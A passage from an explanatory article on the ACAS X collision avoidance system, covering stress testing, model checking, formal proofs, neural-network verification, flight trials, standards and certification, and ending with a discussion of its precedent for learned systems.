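| Ordinary flight | Misses by 900 ft | −20 | −920 |
| Intruder drifts closer | Misses by 150 ft | −26 | −176 |
| Slow pilot, intruder levels off | NMAC | −35 | −35 |
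| Intruder dives at the last moment | NMAC | −42 | −42 |

Both NMACs score better than both misses, and the slow-pilot run scores better than the dive because it is about 1,100 times as likely. The penalty for a miss guides the search before the algorithm has found any NMAC. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) summarizes the reward for ACAS X differently, with an infinite penalty for every run without an NMAC. The first two runs would then score the same, even though the second was closer.

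The ACAS X prototypes came as compiled software with hidden internal state, so the researchers couldn't set the disturbances or the state directly. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator through seeds, numbers that start the generator. The same seed always produces the same "random" values. The search algorithm picks one seed per second, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbances from their usual distributions. To return to an earlier situation, the algorithm restarts the run and replays the same seeds. Engineers can use the same method to reproduce a failure exactly.

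The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow seeds that it has already tried, one per second.
2. On reaching a point it has not explored, continue with random seeds until the run ends.
3. Add up the rewards and update the estimated value of every seed that it followed in the first step.
4. Keep the run if its total is the highest so far.

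In the first step, the algorithm has to balance seeds that have done well against seeds that it has hardly tried. It picks the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the seed's average total so far, N the number of visits to this point, n the number of times it tried this seed, and c a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 20. A seed with an average of −40 after 50 tries scores about −34, and one with an average of −60 after two tries scores about −30. The algorithm picks the second, because two tries say little about it. There are also far too many seeds to try each one, so the algorithm limits how many it considers at each point and raises the limit slowly as visits accumulate.

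*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced the method in 2015. As members of the ACAS X validation team, the researchers later obtained several prototypes from the FAA and ran the search on encounters involving two or three aircraft. They reported their findings to the developers, who used them to assess risk and guide further work.

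*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, also compares ACAS X with TCAS, by searching for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. The algorithm runs two simulators in parallel, one for each system, and gets the highest reward when an NMAC occurs only with ACAS X. If engineers ran the search on ACAS X alone and replayed each NMAC with TCAS, most of the search effort would go to encounters in which both systems fail. The cases found help the developers find weaknesses, but they can't show which system is safer, since the same search with the roles swapped would look for encounters in which only TCAS fails.

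Zou and colleagues' genetic algorithm, described earlier, scored encounters by how close the aircraft came. Adaptive stress testing also weighs how likely each encounter is, using the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator underestimates how often pilots fly against their RA, the algorithm will rank failures that involve this too low. The method also treats the disturbances of successive seconds as independent, so an error that lasts for a whole encounter, such as an altimeter bias, has to be part of the simulator's state. A search that finds no NMAC doesn't show that there is none. Lee and colleagues note that the algorithm approaches the best solution as the number of runs grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee that a finite search will find it.

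### Calculating the probability of a failure

Probabilistic model checking leaves nothing to sampling. It uses the same backward calculation that produced the table, but the table is now fixed, so there is no choice left to optimize. If π(s) is the table's advisory in state s, the probability of an NMAC with k seconds left is

$$P_k(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,P_{k-1}(s')$$

starting from 1 in every NMAC state and 0 elsewhere. In the small worked example given earlier, this gives the 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 chance of an NMAC for aircraft that are level with each other with two seconds left. The same calculation works for any event that engineers can define in terms of states and advisories.

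von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied this to ACAS X. They had no access to the current version, so they rebuilt the logic published in 2011, with the random pilot delay. They wrote their own software because an existing model checker could not handle even a simplified version of the problem. They then asked how likely certain events were from each possible starting state, 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation:

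| Event | Highest probability from any starting state |
| --- | --- |
| NMAC | 692 in a million |
| NMAC, if the pilot always responds at once | 0.023 in a million |
| No advisory, although the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10% | 3,000 in a million |

Immediate responses cut the highest NMAC probability by a factor of about 30,000, so nearly all the remaining risk in this model comes from pilots who respond late. The third row concerns the gap in the alerts just before a collision. The researchers worried that the lack of an alert might mislead the pilot, but found that aircraft rarely get into that situation.

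The model checker also gives the most likely sequence of events behind a failure. In one such sequence, an NMAC occurs even though the pilot responds at once. The ownship starts 1,000 ft below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 ft/min, which would take it well above the intruder in time. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too. Seven seconds later, the system orders a descent, and a second later strengthens it. But the intruder stops climbing and starts to descend just as the first RA comes, and the aircraft end up 100 ft apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou find it encouraging that the most likely failure requires two such precisely timed changes by the intruder.

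They also looked for split advisories, in which the system withdraws an RA and soon issues another. In one case, the system ordered a climb for two seconds, cancelled it, and a second later ordered a descent. The costs may encourage this. Under the head-on values of 2011, a reversal costs 0.01. Cancelling the RA and issuing the opposite one a second later costs slightly less, 0.0099, because the new alert costs 0.01 and the second without an RA earns a reward of 0.0001. The online costs in the 2013 research version remove this advantage by adding 0.05 for ending an RA within 10 seconds and another 0.05 for issuing a new one soon afterwards.

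Their other recommendations concern the grid. For the 2011 table, the model checker computes an average NMAC probability of 4.85 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as the original, and 2.90 in 10,000 on a much finer grid. In 38.8 million simulated encounters without a grid, the probability is about 2.5 in 10,000. A coarse grid therefore seems to overstate the risk, which is at least an error on the safe side.

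Recomputing the table on a finer grid with the same costs unexpectedly led to more NMACs. The new table's expected total cost was still lower, because it alerted less often. Costs that balance NMACs and alerts well on one grid may therefore do so less well on another. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend that engineers set targets for the NMAC and alert rates and search for costs that meet them on the grid they intend to use. When memory is limited, engineers should refine the altitude steps first, because this reduced NMACs by about 15%, compared with less than 1% for refining the vertical rates. They also advise comparing the final candidates in simulation, because the ranking of two tables on one grid does not always hold on another.

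The main weakness of this approach is that it uses the same model as the optimization. It covers every state, but it assumes that the intruder accelerates at random according to a bell curve, that the pilot eventually follows the advisory, and that the system has the exact state. It also leaves out online costs, a second system on the intruder, and horizontal motion.

### Defining and proving a safe region

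In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) determined the positions and speeds from which each advisory is certain to prevent an NMAC if the pilot follows it. They call this set the advisory's safe region, and they derived it without using probabilities.

They assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the ownship also keeps its horizontal course. After a delay, the pilot accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, and then stays at or beyond that rate. For strengthened advisories the acceleration is at least a third of gravity. If the intruder's path passes more than 500 ft to the side, no NMAC is possible. If not, the geometry reduces to a head-on encounter seen from the side. An upward advisory is then safe if, at every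 future time t,

$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad \text{or} \quad h < z(t) - 100$$

where r is the present distance in feet, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's present height above the ownship, and z(t) the least height that a complying pilot gains relative to the intruder by time t. At every moment, the aircraft must be either more than 500 ft apart horizontally or more than 100 ft apart vertically, with the ownship on top.

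Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and approach head-on at a closing speed of 480 knots, and the system orders a climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the pilot responds at once, the ownship climbs 39 ft in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach that rate, and 100 ft in 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are now more than about 5,000 ft apart, because they then take more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 ft horizontally.

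A delay in the pilot's response greatly increases the separation needed, because Jeannin and colleagues allow the pilot to make the worst possible maneuver in the meantime, accelerating at up to a third of gravity. After a 3-second delay, the pilot could be descending at about 1,900 ft/min. The ownship then needs about 17 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder, so the aircraft must be more than 14,000 ft apart for the climb to be safe.

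The researchers proved their regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. They modeled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines sudden changes, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. They proved that if every advisory is in its safe region when the system issues it, an NMAC will never occur. This holds for any number of advisories and for every way of flying them that meets the assumptions, including climbs steeper than advised.

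The formula above is convenient for the proof but hard for a computer to check, because it has to hold at infinitely many times. The researchers derived a second version that needs only a few comparisons for each situation, and proved that the two are equivalent. "No advisory" needs its own rule because the pilot may do anything while no advisory is in effect. It is safe if the system can still issue a safe advisory one second later.

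### Comparing the table with the proof

The proof says nothing about ACAS X until someone checks what its table recommends. Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the table of the thirteenth tuning run of ACAS Xa, one grid point at a time. This version had about 700,000 points for the horizontal motion and 38 million for the vertical logic, more than four times the 8.7 million of the 2011 research version. They checked every combination of horizontal and vertical state, once for pilots who respond immediately and once with a 3-second delay:

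| | No delay | 3-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid points compared | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Safe, or no advisory could make them safe | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Counterexamples | 15.6 billion | 15.2 billion |

A counterexample is a point where the table's choice isn't provably safe but another advisory would be. The 97.7% figure includes both safe points and points where no advisory would be safe, such as when two aircraft are already too close for any manoeuvre to help. It doesn't measure how often pilots would meet a problem, because the grid includes many situations that hardly ever occur. For example, one published counterexample involves an ownship climbing at 10,000 ft/min.

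Another failure occurs in a more ordinary encounter. The intruder is 1,200 ft above the ownship and 4,000 ft away. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If both keep these rates, the ownship will be about 1,000 ft above the intruder when they meet horizontally. The table recommends "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 155 ft, the intruder keeps descending, and the two aircraft pass 67 ft apart.

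The developers traced this to an inaccurate estimate of the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and began to improve that part of the system. Jeannin and colleagues gave them other counterexamples in which an advisory appeared to create a danger, and turned some of these into simulation tests.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples probably aren't real failures. The proof assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, so an advisory that isn't safe by itself counts as a counterexample even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues write that ACAS X would issue a correcting advisory in many of their examples. There were too many counterexamples to check one by one, so the researchers sorted them into groups and examined a few.

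The comparison also stops at the grid points, and most real states fall between them. Interpolation can make the system choose an advisory that isn't the best choice at any neighbouring point. Here is a case with invented costs:

| Advisory | Grid point A | Halfway | Grid point B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Descend | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No advisory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

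The table can recommend a climb at one point and a descent at a neighboring point, while the system issues no advisory halfway between them. Checking only the points in the table would miss this. If all the points around a cell recommend the same advisory, the system issues that advisory everywhere inside the cell, so only cells with mixed recommendations need a closer look.

The comparison left out online costs, intruders with their own collision avoidance systems, and encounters with several intruders. It also left out sensor errors, since the proof assumes the ownship has the intruder's exact position and speed.

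Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. Engineers could add a prohibitive cost for unsafe advisories to the optimization, or have the system add it in flight as one more online cost. They could also add a separate check that replaces the final advisory if it lies outside its safe region. The separate check gives the strongest guarantee as long as the assumptions hold, but it adds a component to the system. The online cost fits most easily into the existing design.

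### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the most obvious gap in the proof. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces it with a two-player game. The ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder's pilot will do, and the intruder's pilot may then respond in the most harmful way. Real pilots are not assumed to try to collide, but a confused pilot can respond the same way by accident.

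The intruder's motion still has to be limited. Suppose the two aircraft are level at the same altitude, the ownship's pilot responds at once to a climb advisory at 1,500 ft/min, and the intruder climbs after it with a steady acceleration of 3 ft/s², the standard deviation in the 2011 model. The ownship gets at most 65 ft above the intruder, after 8.3 seconds. Because the gap doesn't reach 100 ft, a pilot who does only the minimum can't be certain of avoiding an NMAC, however early the alert comes. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore limit both aircraft's vertical acceleration and assume that the ownship can outmanoeuvre the intruder.

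They build a series of models. In the simpler ones, the pilot follows one advisory, either forever or for a limited time. In the most complex, the pilot follows one advisory for a while and then another. Some models let the intruder change its vertical speed or, within bounds, its horizontal closing speed. For each model, they give conditions that ensure safety and prove this in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

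The theorem is also weaker in one respect than the 2015 one, in which Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of following a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that the ownship's pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids one. A pilot who follows the advisory in the gentlest permitted way might not be flying that manoeuvre, as the calculation above illustrates.

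### Replacing the table with a neural network

Engineers have a different verification problem with ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. Julian and colleagues compressed its table for turns with the origami method, and they also trained a neural network to imitate the table. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs from the layer before, so only the weights need to be stored.

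The network has seven inputs (one for each state variable), six hidden layers, and five outputs (the cost of each advisory). The table contains 600 million costs and the network 600,000 weights, so the size falls from 2.4 GB to 2.4 MB. Training took four days.

A network with a small average error in the costs can still choose the wrong advisory, because the two best advisories have nearly the same cost in many states. The researchers therefore penalized the network more for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of another. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% with ordinary training to 90–94%.

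| | Table | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NMACs per 100,000 encounters | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network did better than the table it imitates, even though the table is supposed to be optimal. The network's alert regions are smooth, without the jagged edges mentioned earlier in the table's. In one simulated encounter, the network's left-turn alert came slightly earlier than the table's, which was enough to avoid the NMAC. Julian and colleagues warn that their encounters were mostly near misses, and that earlier alerts could lead to more unnecessary ones in ordinary traffic.

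The network changed the best advisory in 2% of states and the order of the two best in 24%. The second-best advisory matters when an online cost or a message from another aircraft rules out the best one, but this comparison doesn't measure those cases. The network took 0.32 milliseconds per calculation, about 100 times as long as reading the table. A later version by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2019) splits the table among several smaller networks, which shortens the calculation.

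### Checking the network

A neural network can produce an unexpected output anywhere, while a table can be wrong only at its grid points or in the simple formula that interpolates between them. Simulation would probably miss a small region of bad advice, so researchers began to look for ways to prove that there is none.

Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units have positive inputs, the whole network is a linear function, and the simplex algorithm can check whether any input in a given range breaks a property. The difficulty is that a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such combinations.

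*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm so that it rarely has to split the problem into cases. It first ignores the rule for the hidden units, finds a solution to the remaining equations, and then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time. It considers both cases for a unit only if repeated repairs fail. If it finds a solution that also obeys the rule, that solution is a counterexample to the property. If no such solution exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

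They tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has 300 hidden units, and together they have about 600,000 weights. The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "no advisory" does not have the lowest cost | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
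| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the network tested |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network advises either that turn or none | Counterexample found |

These networks became a standard test for verification tools because they are small enough to handle but still difficult, and their inputs have a clear physical meaning. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has included them among its test problems. Katz and colleagues describe the early work on ACAS X networks as a catalyst for the field, whose methods researchers have since applied to other safety-critical systems. They also list a 2019 paper by Julian, Jeannin and others that checks networks against linear approximations of safe regions. That paper joins the two lines of work, because the properties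 it checks come from a theorem about aircraft motion instead of an engineer's intuition.

Each proof covers only the stated property. The properties in the 2017 test concern a single decision, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give a sequence of turns that ends in an NMAC. They also assume exact inputs, so the proofs don't account for sensor errors. Most tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer on an aircraft rounds its results.

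Julian and colleagues wrote in 2016 that neural networks raised significant certification concerns. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still expected that certifying systems of this kind would require new regulatory processes that consider the larger system in which the network operates.

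## Flight trials, standards and certification

Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, the airliner version, which uses the stored table rather than a neural network. Nearly all the evidence for its safety comes from simulations, which include only the sensor errors and crew behaviour that engineers thought to model. So the developers also flew the system in real aircraft, first in staged encounters and then in ordinary traffic.

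### Staged encounters

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), the FAA flew a prototype with the ninth version of the logic in more than 120 encounter scenarios in 2013 to prove the concept. A test of the full system was due in August 2015. Katz and colleagues count two major developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa, with 279 scripted encounters in total. If the 2013 flights were one of the two, the other had fewer than 160 encounters.

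Such flights can't measure collision risk. The aircraft have to stay safely separated, so testers can't stage the encounters that matter most for the risk ratio. The flights also include far too few encounters. Even if the system had handled all 279 perfectly, engineers could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about one encounter in 93, which is too imprecise to choose between two systems that both prevent the great majority of NMACs.

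Engineers can fly an encounter, simulate the same encounter, and compare the two. The ACAS Xa team used its flight data to correct and validate the simulation tools. This may have been the most valuable result of the flights, since the safety case depends on those tools. The team also collected pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems, but Katz and colleagues don't list the problems or describe what the pilots said.

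### Nine months of ordinary flying

In the next trial, line pilots, who operate regular services, flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in whatever traffic they met. According to Katz and colleagues, the main aim of such a trial is to check whether the alerts are acceptable in normal operations. This one showed that the TA logic needed changes and the tracker, which estimates where other aircraft are, needed further adjustment.

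The RA logic is missing from that list, perhaps because RAs are so rare. At the rate EUROCONTROL found in recorded European traffic, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would receive an RA about every six years. RAs are probably more frequent near busy US airports, but a nine-month trial would still produce many more TAs than RAs. The trial could therefore show whether TAs came at sensible times, but it gave little evidence about how crews respond to the new logic in an emergency.

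A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s revealed surveillance problems and led to several changes in alerting, including a higher altitude limit for alerts near the ground.

Castle had listed the operational evaluation as a stage after the formal standard, but the evaluation came first. The standards committee received the final report in March 2017, about 19 months before the standard came out, so the committee could take the findings into account before manufacturers built anything.

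Pilots objected to only one RA in SESAR's simulator trial. Aerospace America reports that ACAS Xa uses the same kind of computer, antennas, control panel and display as TCAS, so a manufacturer could supply it as a software upgrade. The alerts also sound the same, but the FAA warned in 2012 that ACAS Xa might not issue RAs under the same conditions as TCAS, so a crew used to TCAS may see traffic pass close by without hearing an alert.

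### The standard

Manufacturers take their collision avoidance logic from an industry standard, the Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS), rather than designing their own. RTCA's Special Committee 147 in the United States and EUROCAE's Working Group 75 in Europe wrote the standard for ACAS Xa. Their members include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and the unions of pilots and controllers. The design team reported regularly to both groups on safety and alert rates, and other organisations presented their own evaluations. The groups then approved the design by consensus.

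The first edition of RTCA's ACAS X standard, DO-385, is dated 2 October 2018, according to *DO-385 Supplements* (2018). A revision, Change 1, followed in September 2019. EUROCAE's European edition is ED-256. After further changes, the two bodies issued DO-385A and ED-256A. ED-256A, titled *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023), is dated 1 June 2023.

The MOPS for TCAS describe the rules in pseudocode, which each manufacturer has to translate into its own software. The MOPS for ACAS X contain working code in Julia, a programming language for numerical computing, and the manufacturer's software looks up costs in a table that comes with the standard. Katz and colleagues see this as an advantage for manufacturers, who no longer have to turn a complex set of rules into code. To update the logic, a manufacturer loads a new table.

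With a common table, two units from different manufacturers should choose the same advisory from the same measurements. If manufacturers had set their own costs and computed their own tables, each table would have needed a safety study like EUROCONTROL's 140 million simulations, and someone would have had to check every pair of tables for conflicts between aircraft.

### From standard to cockpit

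Equipment built to a standard still needs approval before anyone can fly with it. In the United States, the FAA first issues a Technical Standard Order (TSO), which adopts the MOPS with some changes and sets the requirements a unit must meet for approval. The European aviation regulator, EASA, issues European Technical Standard Orders (ETSOs) for the same purpose. The installer must then show that the unit works in the type of aircraft it is installed in and obtain a type certificate or a supplement to one. The rules for airlines must also allow the new system as a substitute for TCAS, and airlines must train their crews.

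By September 2023, nobody had applied for approval of an ACAS Xa unit, according to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA (Maggard, 2023). This was although the first technical standard order for ACAS Xa, TSO-C219, had been in effect since February 2020 and the FAA had stopped taking new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. EASA had never issued an equivalent to TSO-C219.

European law may explain much of this. The US rule for large jets accepts TCAS II or an equivalent system that can coordinate with older TCAS units, so the FAA could admit ACAS Xa without changing the rule. The European regulation required "ACAS II version 7.1", which excluded ACAS Xa until the European Union changed the text. An airline with international routes had little reason to buy a system it couldn't use in Europe. Manufacturers could also see that a revised order, TSO-C219a, was coming and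 that EASA intended to issue a matching ETSO.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2018 | RTCA publishes DO-385 |
| February 2020 | TSO-C219 takes effect in the United States |
| March 2022 | ICAO adopts provisions for ACAS X |
| June 2022 | EUROCONTROL recommends acceptance in Europe |
| November 2022 | ICAO provisions become applicable |
| June 2023 | EUROCAE publishes ED-256A |
| September 2023 | No manufacturer has yet applied for approval |
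| November 2024 | FAA operating guidance covers ACAS Xa |
| March 2025 | European airspace opens to ACAS Xa |

The FAA's new operating guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), lists four permitted systems: three versions of TCAS II, and ACAS Xa with or without the Xo functions. The entry for ACAS Xa cites TSO-C219a, so by then this revised order had replaced the earlier one, which had attracted no applicants. For installation approval, however, the guidance still refers readers to a document written for TCAS.

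The guidance also mentions an optional feature that TCAS II lacks. Some ACAS Xa units can issue a TA, though not an RA, against an aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B but has no working transponder.

The European date comes from *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a 2026 opinion article by Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager. A year after the Potomac collision, FlightGlobal also reported that US and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X.

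Suchy, the FAA's programme manager, told Aerospace America that regulators would be able to adjust ACAS X much faster than TCAS. Computing a new table takes 10 to 15 minutes, but four years and eight months passed between the first edition of the standard and the European text of its revision, and the FAA was still reviewing the matching order three months later. According to the same article, it took nearly 15 years to prove the TCAS change that followed Überlingen safe and to win regulators' approval. Some of the delay with ACAS X may have come from the pandemic or from slow demand, but most of the work on a change is simulating it, agreeing on it and writing it into law, and a faster computer speeds up only the simulation.

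### What ICAO changed

ICAO sets the international requirements for collision avoidance systems in Annex 10, Volume IV, to the convention that governs civil aviation. Its members must follow these standards or notify ICAO of the differences. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) contains the text for ACAS X. ICAO asked for comments on the proposal in April 2020 and received 57 replies, most of them broadly supportive, from 51 states and six international organisations. After ICAO's council adopted the amendment, only disapproval by a majority of member states could have stopped it, and a state that didn't reply counted as not disapproving.

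The old requirements described TCAS in such detail that ACAS X couldn't meet them all. ICAO kept them for TCAS and wrote separate ones for ACAS X:

| Subject | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal warning time of an RA | 15 to 35 seconds, depending on the sensitivity level | No fixed table of times |
| Time of the TA | No more than 20 seconds before the nominal time of the RA | Early enough for the crew to take the prescribed steps and prepare for an RA |
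| End of an RA | After the encounter passes a set of tests in two successive cycles | When the intruder is no longer a threat |

An inspector can check a limit of "no more than 20 seconds" with a stopwatch, but checking that an alert comes "early enough for the crew" takes evidence about crews. The second requirement therefore depends more on the simulations and trials behind the industry standard. ICAO probably had little choice but to adopt it, because the optimized logic has no fixed warning times.

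For both systems, the amendment also relaxed a limit on false tracks, which are tracks that don't correspond to a real aircraft. For aircraft with Mode S transponders, the type airliners carry, the permitted probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The amendment also covers the Xo functions. One of them lets the crew mark another aircraft as "do not alert", which stops the system from issuing alerts against it. Selecting the wrong aircraft would therefore remove protection against it.

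### What regulators judged

The committees, EUROCONTROL and ICAO examined the common logic once, on behalf of everyone, to decide whether it was good enough. The regulator checks whether each manufacturer's product carries out that logic correctly.

According to Aerospace America, the FAA normally sets a maximum failure rate for aircraft equipment, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but it uses the risk ratio for collision avoidance. Such a limit would make little sense here because the number of collisions depends mostly on how often pilots and controllers let aircraft get too close, which the equipment doesn't control.

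TCAS then supplied the baseline. With TCAS on both aircraft, the article puts the risk of collision 97% below the risk with no system. It gives 98.5% for ACAS Xa and calls this 40% better than TCAS, though the rounded figures would make the remaining risk half as large. Other published comparisons of collision or NMAC risk give a wide range:

| Source | Reduction in risk compared with TCAS |
| --- | --- |
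| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2015 | 59% |
| Aerospace America, about 2017 | 40%, both aircraft equipped |
| ICAO, 2022 | about 20% |
| EUROCONTROL, 2022 | 16% to 24% |

ACAS X's advantage over TCAS shrank as the system came closer to approval, though both the logic and the test encounters had changed. Acceptance did not depend on the earlier, larger figures. ICAO argued that ACAS X meets the existing requirements, works alongside TCAS 7.1, and does somewhat better on both collision risk and unnecessary alerts.

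The approval did not depend on the proof of optimality. The simulations would have given the same risk ratio for the same table even if engineers had filled it in by guesswork. This is reassuring because the proof has limits, but it also means that the approval is no more reliable than the simulations.

### The table as software

Ordinary software assurance covers the second question, whether a unit works as the standard specifies. Aviation software developers follow DO-178C, which requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

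According to Maggard, the order for ACAS Xa classifies a missing RA (one that comes late or not at all when a threat is present) or an incorrect RA as hazardous, and a false RA as major, one step less severe. Software must meet Level B if its failure could cause a missing or incorrect RA without any warning to the crew. The FAA tolerates a higher probability of such failures than it usually does for hazardous failures, because pilots and controllers also watch for traffic. However, it doesn't let manufacturers use that argument to lower the classification.

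The FAA first added these categories to its guidance on TCAS, after a 2006 collision over Brazil between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet whose crew had not noticed that its transponder and TCAS were off. Neither aircraft received an alert. Earlier TCAS orders had listed only loss of function as a failure, with no category for an RA that should have been issued but wasn't. The FAA later carried the new categories over to ACAS Xa, so they did not arise from worries about a computed table. Maggard found that some applicants and FAA certification offices still rated an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor, or as having no effect on safety.

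Maggard's presentation has no separate category for the cost table. The table comes with the standard, so a manufacturer presumably has to show that its unit stores the table without errors and returns the right costs, but not that the costs are sensible.

A memory fault that makes the cost of "no advisory" too low can leave the crew without an RA. This fault counts as hazardous, and software assurance is designed to catch it. A unit that works exactly as the standard specifies can also give no corrective RA if its table favours "no advisory" in a slow convergence, as happened in some of EUROCONTROL's very close encounters. Only the people who approved the table could have objected to this behaviour, and they accepted it.

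### Doubts, and what became of them

In its study for EASA, EUROCONTROL recommended that ACAS Xa be considered acceptable for European operations, despite the shortcomings described earlier. It responded to the remaining doubts mostly by arguing that the problem would be rare or by promising to watch for it.

One concern was that ACAS Xa caused vertical deviations of more than 300 ft more often than TCAS, which might take an aircraft into the path of a third. EUROCONTROL replied that encounters with several aircraft are uncommon, so these deviations should seldom set off further RAs. Another concern was that ACAS Xa issued RAs to six aircraft that were climbing or descending at less than 1,500 ft/min to level off 1,000 ft from other traffic, while TCAS issued only one. These are the alerts that European controllers most wanted to eliminate, but six is very few in 12 million flight hours,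 and the total number of RAs for all level-offs 1,000 ft from other traffic fell sharply.

A broader weakness was that the simulations used encounters representing traffic from 2015 to 2018 and included no future procedures. EUROCONTROL argued that total traffic in 2022 was comparable because of the pandemic, and asked for monitoring of ACAS Xa in service to catch risks the simulations had missed. It also wanted training material to tell crews that a timely TA doesn't always come before an RA. EUROCONTROL has since published an *ACAS Guide* for crews and controllers, which covers both systems.

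Monitoring is practical because, according to Katz and colleagues, TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast details of each RA and of the aircraft that caused it, and research organisations and regulators collect these messages. ICAO noted that states with monitoring programmes would have to update the software that reads the messages and train their accident investigators on the new system. It expected some of them to need longer than the one or two years it allowed for most states.

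Such monitoring can reveal unnecessary RAs quickly but missing ones much more slowly, because a unit that issues no RA has none to broadcast. To find missing RAs, analysts would have to search radar tracks for close encounters and check which of the aircraft carried ACAS Xa.

### How many aircraft carry it

In 2015, MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected ACAS Xa to reach more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft. In its 2012 concept, the FAA predicted that users would install the system voluntarily for its benefits, so no mandate would be needed.

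An airline that already has TCAS 7.1 complies with the law, and ICAO describes ACAS X as an additional option. The main gain for an airline that switches is fewer unnecessary RAs, which are rare for any one aircraft. ACAS X also improves safety, but a single airline would find this hard to notice because collisions are so rare with TCAS.

It is unclear how many airliners carry ACAS Xa in late 2026, or which manufacturers sell it. Bianco writes that it has been operational on commercial aircraft "for years" and is replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics, but he gives no number of aircraft and names no supplier. His account is hard to reconcile with Maggard's September 2023 report that no manufacturer had applied for approval. In early 2026, FlightGlobal described a bill, not yet law, that would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption, which suggests that adoption was still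 limited.

### Is it a precedent for learned systems?

Bianco argues that the public debate about artificial intelligence in air traffic management comes too late, because the FAA has already approved a system that came out of machine learning and overrides controllers in an emergency. He says it was approved because it acts only as a last resort, works only against aircraft with suitable equipment, and took some 15 years to verify.

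He overstates the technology when he writes that modern versions compress the table with deep neural networks. Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop ACAS X, describe this as recent research, and the published standard for ACAS Xa supplies a table. That table was calculated from a model that engineers wrote down, not trained on examples. Learning from data was used mainly in the encounter models for testing and in the automated search for better costs.

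ACAS Xa took no new authority from controllers. Pilots already had to follow a TCAS resolution advisory over a controller's instruction, and controllers already had to stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft that reported one. Regulators had settled these rules for TCAS, which used handwritten logic, so for ACAS Xa they had to decide only whether a different method of choosing the same advisories was acceptable.

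The approval sets a precedent in one respect, because regulators accepted a decision rule made of millions of numbers that no person wrote and no reviewer could read in full. They relied on its measured performance against a known baseline and on every manufacturer using the same numbers. A neural network could in principle go through the same process. A committee could publish one fixed set of weights, compare it with TCAS in the same simulations, and test each unit against the reference code.

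The case for certifying a neural network would be weaker in two ways. A network is harder to check than a table because it can give an unexpected output for any input. Many proposed uses of neural networks also have no equivalent of TCAS as a baseline, no accepted risk ratio, and no pilot who carries out the decision.

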